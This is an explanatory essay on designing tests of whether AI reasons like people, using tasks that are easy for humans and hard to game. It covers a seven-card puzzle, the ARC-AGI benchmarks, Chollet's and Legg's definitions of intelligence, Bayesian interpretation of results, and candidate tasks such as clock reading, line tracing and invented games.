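# Testing whether AI matches human reasoning with easy tasks that are hard to game

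## Why test AI with tasks that people find easy

Researchers mostly measure artificial intelligence (AI) with tests that are also hard for people, such as olympiad mathematics or graduate physics. A smaller group of tests uses tasks that an ordinary adult can finish in seconds or minutes without training. In theory, a system that reasons as people do should not fail these tasks, so a failure suggests that it lacks some part of human reasoning. Rafael Harth's essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), which argued that human-level AI was probably more than ten years away, used a small puzzle of this kind.

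Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Each of four consecutive cards sits between two cards with matching numbers, and each of the other three sits between two cards with different numbers. What could the seven numbers be? The puzzle can be solved with pencil and paper and is worth trying before reading on.

Writing 0 on every card, a natural first try, fails because all seven cards then have matching neighbours and the puzzle allows only four. Changing one card to a 5 also fails, because only the two cards beside it then have unequal neighbours. The 5 itself sits between two 0s, so five cards still have matching neighbours.

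The puzzle is easier to solve if we label the cards 1 to 7 around the circle and let cards 2, 3, 4 and 5 be the run of four. Card 2 sits between cards 1 and 3, so those two show the same number. Card 4 sits between cards 3 and 5, so card 5 shows that number too. In the same way, card 3 forces cards 2 and 4 to match, and card 5 forces cards 4 and 6 to match. Cards 1 to 6 therefore read A-B-A-B-A-B. The other three cards, 6, 7 and 1, must each have neighbours that differ. Card 7 sits between a B and an A, so A and B are different numbers. Card 1 sits between card 7 and a B, so card 7 can't be B. Card 6 sits between an A and card 7, so card 7 can't be A. Card 7 therefore needs a third number, and 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 works. Every other answer is the same pattern with other numbers or another starting card.

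Solving the puzzle takes no knowledge beyond what a neighbour is. Harth gives a method that needs no insight. You write seven different letters, then go through the four matching conditions one at a time, changing a letter whenever you need to meet a condition. But the steps depend on each other, and a blind guess rarely works, because only 42 of the 2,187 ways to put 0s, 1s and 2s on seven cards are right, or about 2%. Harth judged that many people could solve the puzzle with a little thought, but he reported no trials with people, so a serious test would have to check his estimate.

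He then gave the puzzle to several language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. In April 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June, GPT-4 wrote out a chain of reasoning first. Its answer was still usually wrong but occasionally right, which had never happened with the older version. By early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was also checking its conclusions and starting again when a check failed. In a very long transcript, it reached the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong sequence. DeepSeek's R1 did solve the puzzle. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out and check intermediate steps before it answers.

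These are a handful of transcripts, mostly the first one Harth got from each model, so they don't give success rates. They are also out of date. The puzzle has been on the public web since February 2025, so a current model may have been trained on the solution, and a correct answer from it would be weak evidence of reasoning.

### Recalling an answer and working one out

Expert exams are awkward tests for AI because much of their difficulty comes from how much a candidate must have learned, and a language model has read far more than any candidate. Harth gives an example from algebra in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a two-sentence proof of a theorem about abelian groups, a standard object in university mathematics. Very few people could have written it. But the proof just names two powerful facts and combines them, and Harth argues that nearly all of the work was done by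 the mathematicians who developed those concepts. Someone grading the proof could not distinguish a model that would have found the idea itself from one that had read it.

A model can rely much less on memory to solve the seven-card puzzle. Harth picked it because it takes several dependent steps, is about as easy as such a problem can be, and probably doesn't resemble any problem in the literature.

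Greg Kamradt made a similar case in an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* in 2025. Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the best-known benchmarks of this type (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems). He said that other organisations go for "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems, and that he did not need more proof that AI could do many things better than he could. Each of his foundation's tasks teaches a small new skill within the question, then checks whether the solver learned it. The foundation tries the tasks on people first.

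Kamradt also offered a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine as broadly capable as a person. By his definition, AGI has arrived once nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. One advantage of this definition is that a single good counterexample refutes a claim of AGI. However, people might run out of counterexamples only because they stopped looking or looked at the wrong sort of problems.

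A model can perform very differently on expert tests and easy tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet its scores on a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from Kamradt's foundation were low enough to puzzle the company. The low scores were partly due to how the test was run. Enabling two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, tripled the score. The contrast was therefore real but smaller than the first scores implied.

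Easy tasks test whether a system can work out something it has not met before, while relying as little as possible on what it already knows. They don't replace expert tasks when expertise matters, so a hospital that wants to know whether a model can read scans should test it on scans.

### Moravec's observation

Researchers have long observed that different tasks are hard for people and for machines. The best-known statement of this comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a cleaner pair of examples. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in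 a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for an enormously long time, so people do both superbly and without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still clumsy at it. Erdil finds this incomplete, since basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction for evolution to have made people so good at it. He suggests that the pattern feels backwards because people judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo the average one. Muscle control looks easy because nearly everyone is good at it, while very few people are good at research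 mathematics.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these tasks because they are either boring or hopeless. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks, where people and machines differ, will see a strong inverse relationship between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines. He also notes that computer vision was a stock example of a skill that would be hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012, using ideas that largely predated Moravec's book.

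Narayanan's argument seems right as a criticism of forecasts based on Moravec's paradox. But a test designer needs only *some* tasks that are easy for people and hard for current machines, and designers who look for such tasks deliberately aren't misled by that selection. They still can't assume that a task will be hard for a machine because a child can do it, so someone has to try it on both people and machines.

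Moravec's observation only loosely fits puzzles like Harth's. Moravec counted intelligence tests among the things computers could do well, and the seven-card puzzle resembles a question from one. He listed seeing and walking as hard for computers, but the easy tasks that language models failed in the early 2020s often required abstract reasoning in an unfamiliar form and hardly any perception.

### The ARC grid format

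The main example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The accompanying paper proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how well it performs any particular one. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes each task as a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver works out the single hidden rule that turns every input into its output, then applies it to a new input.

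A simple task in this format might give the solver three example pairs of grids, each with an input and an output. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with the green outline of a square, and the output is identical except that the inside of the square is yellow. The second input has two green outlines, one with a gap in its side, and only the closed one is yellow inside in the output. The third has a single closed shape with crooked edges, which is also yellow inside in the output. The solver then gets a larger grid with five green shapes and has to produce the output cell by cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

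The solver isn't told the rule, which is something like "fill in the closed shapes". After the first pair, a solver might think the rule is about squares, which the third pair rules out, or that every outline should be filled, which the second pair rules out. The task requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that a shape is one object and has an inside and an outside. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't reveal the next, and two or three examples are far too few for the statistical pattern-matching that works when data are plentiful. A person sees colours, while a language model typically gets rows of digits in which each digit stands for a colour.

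According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but uses rules with more steps, and people need about 300 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the pairs with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, each with at least six levels. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover even the aim of the game by trying things. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people who were also new to the game.

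### How models come to pass a test they used to fail

A model that fails an easy task one year may well pass it the next, and the reason matters. One possible reason is scaling, in which developers train models on more data with more computing power, or let them compute for longer before answering. This improves performance on many tasks that nobody had in mind. Another is targeted training, in which developers train a model on the test's own items, on imitations of them, or on other data made to raise the score. A model trained this way can do well on the test and still fail when the questions change, much like a pupil who has drilled past exam papers.

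The usual defence is a private set of test items that the organisers keep from developers and the public and use for official scoring. This stops a model from memorising the answers, but it protects less against training on imitations. A developer can generate huge numbers of tasks in the style of the public ones, and if the private items share that style, the model has practised for them. Harth's puzzle is a single item with a published solution, so it lacks the protection of a private set.

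A task is hard to game if a system without the ability being tested is unlikely to pass it by guessing, search, recall or special training. Being easy for people doesn't make a task hard to game, so a designer has to ensure each property separately.

By December 2026 models were proving major theorems. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Models have also largely solved all three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and, in the more favourable of two test setups, 100% on the third. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 99.9% on the third version in September, but the foundation declined to call it AGI (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Easy tasks that the best models fail are now much harder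 to find than in 2023, and the problem for a test designer is to choose ones whose results would still be informative.

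## Deciding what a pass or a failure would show

A test result can be good evidence for one claim about a system and poor evidence for another, so a designer has to settle on the claim before choosing tasks. For example, someone could cite GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 to show that Astra plays the benchmark's games as well as people do, learns new games as efficiently, or reasons about them in the same way, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

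### Same answers, efficient learning and similar reasoning

To show that an AI gets the same answers as people, a tester needs its success rate and that of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call getting the same answers, by whatever method, human-level performance. They show that testers can't assume they know what people would answer. They gave 117 people samples from nine well-known benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement, and on average people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so a model that matched every official answer there would have been quite unlike people. Many of those questions have no single right answer, so the gap between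 official and human answers should be smaller for grid puzzles, but only a trial with people can confirm that.

To support a claim about learning efficiency, the tester also has to know what the AI and the people knew beforehand and how much practice each had. ARC-AGI-3 covers part of this by counting moves, and ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence of efficiency in moves, but Astra looks less efficient when measured by cost. Its best run cost about $19,000, while the foundation valued the energy a player's brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Counting moves also leaves out everything Astra learned in training.

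A pass may not show that the solver has acquired a skill. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that finds the rule in an ARC-AGI-1 task can reuse it in closely related problems. For instance, a person who has worked out that closed shapes turn yellow could also spot an output grid that breaks the rule. If a model can only produce the required grid, its score overstates what it has learned.

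Right answers are not enough to show that an AI reasons by a process similar to ours. A system could solve mathematics problems perfectly by methods no person would use, and a less accurate system could be more like us. Ying and colleagues want to know whether a system makes the mistakes people make, is unsure where people are unsure, and varies in its answers as a population does. Even a system that matched people's errors perfectly might reach its judgements through entirely non-human internal workings, so a tester who wants to claim that it reasons by a similar process also needs evidence of how it reached its answers.

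Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking them. Most human players probably don't do this, but it would be odd to hold it against Astra. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call that mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". In their example, a system that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a system with a general method can, even if people use a different one. So what counts is how far the method generalises. If that is right, most designers of easy tests don't need to claim that an AI's process is similar to people's. They can claim human-level answers on unfamiliar tasks, or efficient learning, and both are easier to check.

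### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet tried to make the idea of learning efficiency exact in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. He objected to judging a system by its skill at a given task, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His definition instead compares how much new skill a system gains with how much information it needed to gain it. With some subscripts left out, his formula is

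$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks that the average covers.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that the system has to reach on the task, and $\omega_T$ is a weight for how much that skill is worth, which a person has to choose.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of experience that brings the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that curriculum.
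- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty. It is high when the simplest solution that fits the training examples is little help with the real task.
- $P_T$ stands for priors, or how much of the solution the system had before it started.
- $E_{T,C}$ is experience, or how much relevant new information the system received along the way.

Chollet expresses difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The other needs experience of 0.5 and gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. A normal benchmark would give them equal scores, but by Chollet's measure the system that needed less experience is twice as intelligent on this task.

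Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had the same problem with a measure of intelligence from his doctoral work. His measure also depended on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, which changed how much each task counted. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had come to see human intelligence in a human environment as the natural reference point. Chollet's measure leaves a similar choice to the tester, who must set its weights and scope.

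The ARC tasks are a practical stand-in for the formula. They are meant to require only core knowledge, which keeps priors low, and they give only a few examples, which keeps experience low. This works well for people but less well for a language model that may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, because then nobody knows how large the formula's denominator is. Accuracy scores alone can also hide big differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey presents this as support for Chollet, but it compares running costs, which are different from the information in his formula.

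*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on Chollet's idea may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. I think the second worry is the serious one for a test designer, because the formula averages over a scope of tasks and the result only holds for that scope. When ARC Prize explained why it didn't regard Astra as AGI, it pointed out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, which much of the real world lacks.

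### Legg's criterion

Legg's test for AGI measures breadth. It resembles Greg Kamradt's definition, but Legg has said more about how to search for problems the AI can't solve. He told Patel that there might always be some task, in principle, that people can do and the machine can't. But if people can't find one with some effort, then "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI".

In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg described a two-stage test for AGI. The AI first takes a large battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how people typically do. If it falls short on any of them, it isn't an AGI. If it gets through, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team can try whatever they like and look inside the system. If they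 find nothing, Legg would accept that the AI has reached what he calls "minimal AGI", minimal because typical people don't write symphonies or invent new physics. At the time, he thought the team would easily find such tasks, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

This improves on waiting for people to run out of ideas because it sets how long they search and what they have access to, but the result still depends on who is searching. The test also mostly measures what the AI can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. A system trained in advance on every ordinary task could do very well by Legg's criterion and badly by Chollet's. The team can best guard against this by including tasks that the system must learn on the spot, such as a newly invented card game.

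### How much a result should change your mind

Under Legg's rule, one good counterexample refutes the claim, but even a thousand passes don't guarantee a pass on the next task. The difference between what a failure and a pass show is smaller with a single easy task, and Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence, can measure it. All the numbers in this example are made up.

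Suppose a tester puts the chance that a system has some ability at 0.3, and a system with the ability passes the task 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would have the ability, and 270 of those would pass. If 10% of the other 700 also pass, through luck or a shortcut (a way to the right answer that doesn't use the ability), that adds 70 passes. Systems with the ability then account for 270 of the 340 passes, so a pass raises the probability from 0.3 to about 0.79. But if 60% of the systems without the ability pass, they add 420 passes, and a pass raises the probability only to about 0.39.

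The same 30 able systems fail in both cases. They make up 30 of the 660 failures when the task is hard to pass by a shortcut, and 30 of the 310 when it isn't.

| Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 |

People often treat a failure on an easy task as stronger evidence than a pass, which is right when the task is easy to pass without the ability and hard to fail with it. In the table's middle row, for example, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while a failure divides them by four. In the top row the two are equally strong, because a pass multiplies the odds by nine and a failure divides them by nine. The bottom row is the reverse case, where something unrelated to the ability makes half of the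 able systems fail, so a failure is much weaker evidence.

Adding more tasks of the same kind probably helps little, because a shortcut that works on one puzzle in a set probably works on most of them. With the middle row's figures, a second pass would raise the probability from 0.39 to 0.49 if the two tasks were independent, but by less if the same shortcut works on both. Nobody knows the true rates for a real test, but a designer can roughly estimate how easy a test is to pass without the ability by giving it to simple programs that plainly lack it.

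### Failures of perception and reading

Cases like the bottom row may be common in practice. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish *performance*, how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, from *competence*, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can fail. They say researchers are quick to suspect that a language model has passed without competence, but rarely consider that a competent model might have failed.

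When a model fails an ARC-style puzzle, the obvious likely cause is perception. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this on three sets of visual puzzles that resemble ARC. They had a model describe each picture in words, one picture at a time so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and then had a model solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, which uses small grids, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, where the solver works out which objects make a board light up, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% unaided and 82.5% with descriptions written by GPT-4o, not far below GPT-4o's own 93%. The researchers also reviewed the models' failures by hand and traced about 80% to perception.

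I'd be careful with the 80%. The researchers attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread the grid, they didn't count any reasoning errors that followed. In their sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, the descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 as better perception exposed other weaknesses. GPT-4o still failed most of the tasks. These models are also old by now. Still, the ACRE result is hard to dismiss, and it means a low score on a visual puzzle isn't by itself evidence of poor reasoning.

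Text has a similar problem, because a language model receives tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, rather than letters. Its input therefore doesn't directly contain the information it needs to count the letters in a word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenisation among the things that can affect a model's performance, along with the format of the prompt and of the answer. The paper mentions a test of whether a model understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A model that couldn't answer in the required format could still show this competence in the probabilities it assigned to the alternative answers.

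It isn't always clear what counts as an unrelated difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did at least as well as the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

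Both sides can be right, depending on the claim. Trouble with counting is a fair excuse if the claim is that models understand analogies, but not if the claim is that they get the same answers as people on simple letter puzzles, because people managed to count. A designer who cares about the underlying ability should present the same puzzle in several forms, such as a picture, rows of digits and a description. A system that passes in one form and fails in another probably has a problem with input. The same check is worth doing on people, who find ARC puzzles far harder as rows of digits, as Wang and colleagues point out.

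### People fail easy tasks too

People are not perfectly general reasoners either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 2024, gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules but is very hard to play in your head. People also often get easy questions wrong because they misread them or stop paying attention.

This matters most for rules that let a single failure decide the result. An able system that passes each task 90% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 12% chance of getting 20 tasks in a row right. A tester who treated any wrong answer as disproof would reject it seven times out of eight, and would reject most people too. Legg's criterion only makes sense if "fails" means doing clearly worse than people on a *type* of task, over enough attempts to tell. One transcript of a model getting the seven-card puzzle wrong is therefore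 weak evidence that it can't do that puzzle under those conditions, while twenty failures in twenty attempts would be strong evidence.

### Short tasks and long work

Easy tasks take minutes, but much of the work people would want from a human-level AI takes weeks or years. In early 2025, Rafael Harth and his commenters argued about how the two are related, in the post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* and its comments.

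Harth thinks the human brain uses two separate components for intellectual work. One generates the thoughts that pop into your head. The other assesses them, as when you mull over an idea and gradually realise it was worse than it seemed. In his view, language models had only the generator. Many tests don't reveal this because people either see the answer at once or never get it, which he remembered being true of most questions on his last IQ test. Assessment matters for what he calls sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, as in the seven-card puzzle.

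He accepted that a generator could in principle reason this way by reading its own output and adding to it, and that AI companies had started to train models to do so. But he guessed that the newest models could manage about four steps in a row, and he thought that AGI would have to figure out more than a smart person can in ten years. He admitted that he had made these numbers up. He also wrote that models were arguably much worse at reasoning that nobody can easily check, and worse still at inventing new concepts, like dietary fibre, that make a problem easier to think about.

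One commenter pointed out that models had improved hugely at step-by-step problems within a year and weren't much worse than the best eighth-graders at some competition mathematics. Harth replied that these were all short tasks, and that he cared about progress from what a smart person can do in five minutes to what they can do in an hour, then a day, and so on. The commenter accepted that scale but drew the opposite conclusion from it. If models could do half of the mathematics tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and that length doubled every six months, they could do half of the 64-hour tasks in three and a half years.

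Harth didn't believe in the doubling. He expected models to gain something like one more reliable step every few months, because DeepSeek's R1 model kept rechecking things it had already got right, which suggested to him that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument. Another commenter thought R1 rechecked its work because DeepSeek hadn't trained it to be brief.

Part of the disagreement is about how errors add up. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a system with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a 15-step task. It would succeed about 46% of the time, and less than 1% of the time on a 100-step task. On that view, a model can do very well on short tests and still be useless for long work, and small gains in reliability would make a huge difference. But the calculation assumes that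 the system never catches a mistake. A commenter on Harth's essay noted that a person who thinks about a problem for a month takes many wrong steps, but these hardly affect the result as long as the person can correct them.

Progress since then has been faster than Harth expected. He wrote that models clearly couldn't yet do long-form autonomous research. Less than two years later, models were proving major theorems, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. That pace is hard to reconcile with one extra step every few months. The commenter's extrapolation looks much closer, and if anything too cautious for mathematics. But proofs can be checked, so Harth expected models to learn this kind of reasoning first, and the results are weaker evidence against his doubts about questions with no clear feedback. They also don't show whether the brain has a separate component for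 assessing thoughts. Harth's forecast relied on that claim, though he conceded that this part of his argument was shaky.

The proofs also complicate the use of short tests. Anyone who had taken GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of a limit on its longer work would have been badly wrong. High scores on short tests don't show that a model can do longer work either, since it can pass every five-minute puzzle and still lose track of a project in its second week. A test meant to support claims about week-long projects has to include some, even though they aren't easy tasks.

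## Finding candidate tasks

Most easy tasks are no use for a test, because the best models pass them too. The ones worth trying usually have these features:

- The tester can explain the task in about a minute. With longer instructions, a wrong answer may only mean that the solver misread a rule.
- It needs no expert knowledge. A task that turns on facts favours the model, and some people fail it for lack of schooling.
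- Anyone, or a short program, can check the answer. Otherwise the score partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, and people often disagree with official answers, as Ying and colleagues found.
- It takes several steps that depend on each other. A solver can often answer a one-step question from memory, but a longer chain has intermediate results that nobody has written down.
- A guess is very unlikely to be right. Blind guessing earns a sixth of the marks when each question has six options.
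- Nothing close to it is in print, including on the web. Otherwise the model may have learned the answer, or a method that produces it.
- The designer can make endless fresh versions. A published item soon stops being informative, and a tester needs many attempts to tell a slip from an inability.

Some of these features conflict. Extra steps make a task harder for people as well as for models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the reasoning systems of the time could consistently find and apply a single rule but struggled when several rules interacted. ARC Prize therefore built tasks with interacting rules, which also took people much longer. Fresh versions also have a drawback, because a developer can generate similar puzzles and train a model on them.

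### Everyday questions and altered alphabets

The easiest candidates to write are short questions about ordinary situations. SimpleBench, for example, has over 200 of these in multiple-choice form, covering space and time, social situations and trick wording. Winograd questions are an older version, in which the solver works out who or what a pronoun refers to.

Here is an invented question in the same spirit. A waiter fills a glass with 200 ml of water and spills 10 ml on each of the three steps down to the garden. He holds the glass upside down over a plant for a minute, then carries it back up the steps. How much water is in the glass? A solver who only subtracts the spills will answer 170 ml, or 140 ml if they count the steps twice. The glass is empty, because the water poured out when the waiter turned it upside down. The question tests whether the solver keeps track of the situation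 when the wording suggests arithmetic.

The best models have caught up with the average person on SimpleBench, where nine people averaged 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, according to a benchmark newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. In September, Tabbit (2026), a site that tracks such results, listed Fable 5.1 at above 86%.

The format also has weaknesses. Someone has to think up each new trick, and a trick works less well on a solver who expects one. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces the standard prompt, which tells the model to "always pick the most realistic answer", a fairly strong hint to ignore the arithmetic in a question like the one about the waiter.

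Letter-string analogies are easier to produce in bulk. A model may have read similar puzzles that use the ordinary alphabet, so researchers change the alphabet. Suppose the whole alphabet is H R D P A M W N. If HRD becomes HRP, what does PAM become? P comes straight after D in this alphabet, so the rule seems to be that the last letter moves on by one. W comes after M, so the answer is PAW. A solver who slips back into the usual order will write PAN, which makes the error easy to recognise. The puzzle tests whether a solver can apply a familiar relation, "next", when habit gives the wrong answer.

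A careful solver could argue that PAP is an equally good answer, because the rule might be "change the last letter to P". A second example, in which RDP becomes RDA, rules that out. Designers of analogies need to look for such alternatives, since a model that finds one will be marked wrong despite defensible reasoning.

Taylor Webb's group disagreed with Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell about much older models. The best models of late 2026 probably don't often get PAM wrong, given how well they do on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are much harder to find. A designer should probably assume that simple letter strings no longer separate people from the best models, and try longer ones.

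### Clocks and tangled lines

Visual tasks stayed hard for longer. ClockBench consists of questions about pictures of analogue clocks. The model first decides whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, reads it. It then adds or subtracts some time, turns one of the hands, or converts the time to another time zone. For example, if a clock shows 10:08 and the minute hand turns 90 degrees clockwise, the new time is 10:23. The reading part tests only whether the model can measure the positions of the two hands and combine them, because the hour hand's exact position depends on the minutes.

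People scored 90.7% on ClockBench. The best model in the first round of results scored 13.3%, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported. In ClockBench's own later table, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers without long reasoning led the models with 39.4%, while the "thinking" version scored 14.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a similar gap, with 32.8% for the chat version and 11.1% for the version set to reason hard. ClockBench's developers suggest that the task may require reasoning within the image, which would explain why more reasoning in words didn't help.

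Those models are all about a year old or older, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. In March, *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still found that models which did well on complex visual reasoning had trouble with clocks in real scenes. The paper also covers how to improve clock reading, which is a problem for using clocks to test reasoning. Clock reading is a narrow, learned convention that a developer can teach directly, and a pass would then show little beyond that training. The time-zone questions also need some geography.

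Following a line through a tangle requires less schooling. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 visual questions of the kind found in children's books and tests of early development. In one, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver matches each item to its bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview described each route in words, switched lines at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

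Chen and colleagues think that people pick out a curve and follow it through the crossings, whereas the models turn it into a list of verbal directions. Nothing in that list keeps the curve separate from its neighbours, so the models can make a mistake at each crossing. This explanation is plausible given the transcripts, but a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. The results also varied a lot between similar tasks. Gemini got 83.3% on one set of questions about lines and 13.2% on another, while people got 100% and 89.5%, so a designer who had tried only one set would have badly misjudged the model.

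In January 2026, adults averaged 94.1% on all of BabyVision, and Gemini had the best model score at 49.7%. By August, Alibaba's Qwen team had reported 65.7% for a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its predecessor of the same size had scored 28.9%. The new model reached 85.6% "with CI", presumably a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs as it works. A program can follow a line pixel by pixel, so that score may reflect a method no person would use. That would undermine a claim about how well the model sees, though not a claim that the system can sort out tangled lines.

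BabyVision also has two faults that a designer could avoid. Its pictures came from web searches, so many of them may have been in a model's training data. And the puzzle matching three items to three bins has only six possible answers, so a random guess has a one in six chance of being right. Someone who knows that food waste often goes in a green bin, as it does in this puzzle, has a one in two chance. A computer-drawn tangle of lines joining eight letters to eight numbers would be new each time and have 40,320 possible answers.

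### Newly invented games

New games are attractive because a player has to learn during the test. One proposal is to invent three simple board games and hold a tournament in each between several language models and some people, all of whom get the rules at the start. The organisers would rate the players with Elo, the system chess uses to rank players by their results against each other, and average the ratings over the three games. They would repeat the tournament every year with the same games and new people. If newer models steadily approached the human players' ratings, that would be evidence of general improvement. If every generation played about equally badly, that would suggest that ordinary progress isn't producing the ability to learn new games.

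The tournament isolates how well a player can turn unfamiliar rules into a plan, but reusing the same games each year is risky because later models can train on any published rules or records of play. It would be safer to invent new games each year and keep a few old ones secret so that ratings can be compared across years. Ratings also take many games to settle, and players improve as they play, so the organisers should record early games separately if they care about how well players do when a game is new to them.

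Inventing a game that is really new is also surprisingly hard. A game might use a row of seven squares, with a red counter on the first and a blue counter on the last. Red goes first, and players take turns moving their own counter one or two squares towards the other. The counters can't pass each other or share a square, and a player who can't move loses. Should red's first move be one square or two?

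Red should move two squares, which reduces the gap between the counters from five empty squares to three. If blue then moves one, red moves two, and if blue moves two, red moves one. Either way the gap closes and blue is stuck. But only the size of the gap matters, so this is equivalent to the old game in which players take one or two matches from a pile. The winning method, leaving your opponent a multiple of three, is in many puzzle books, so a model that recognised the game would not have to work anything out.

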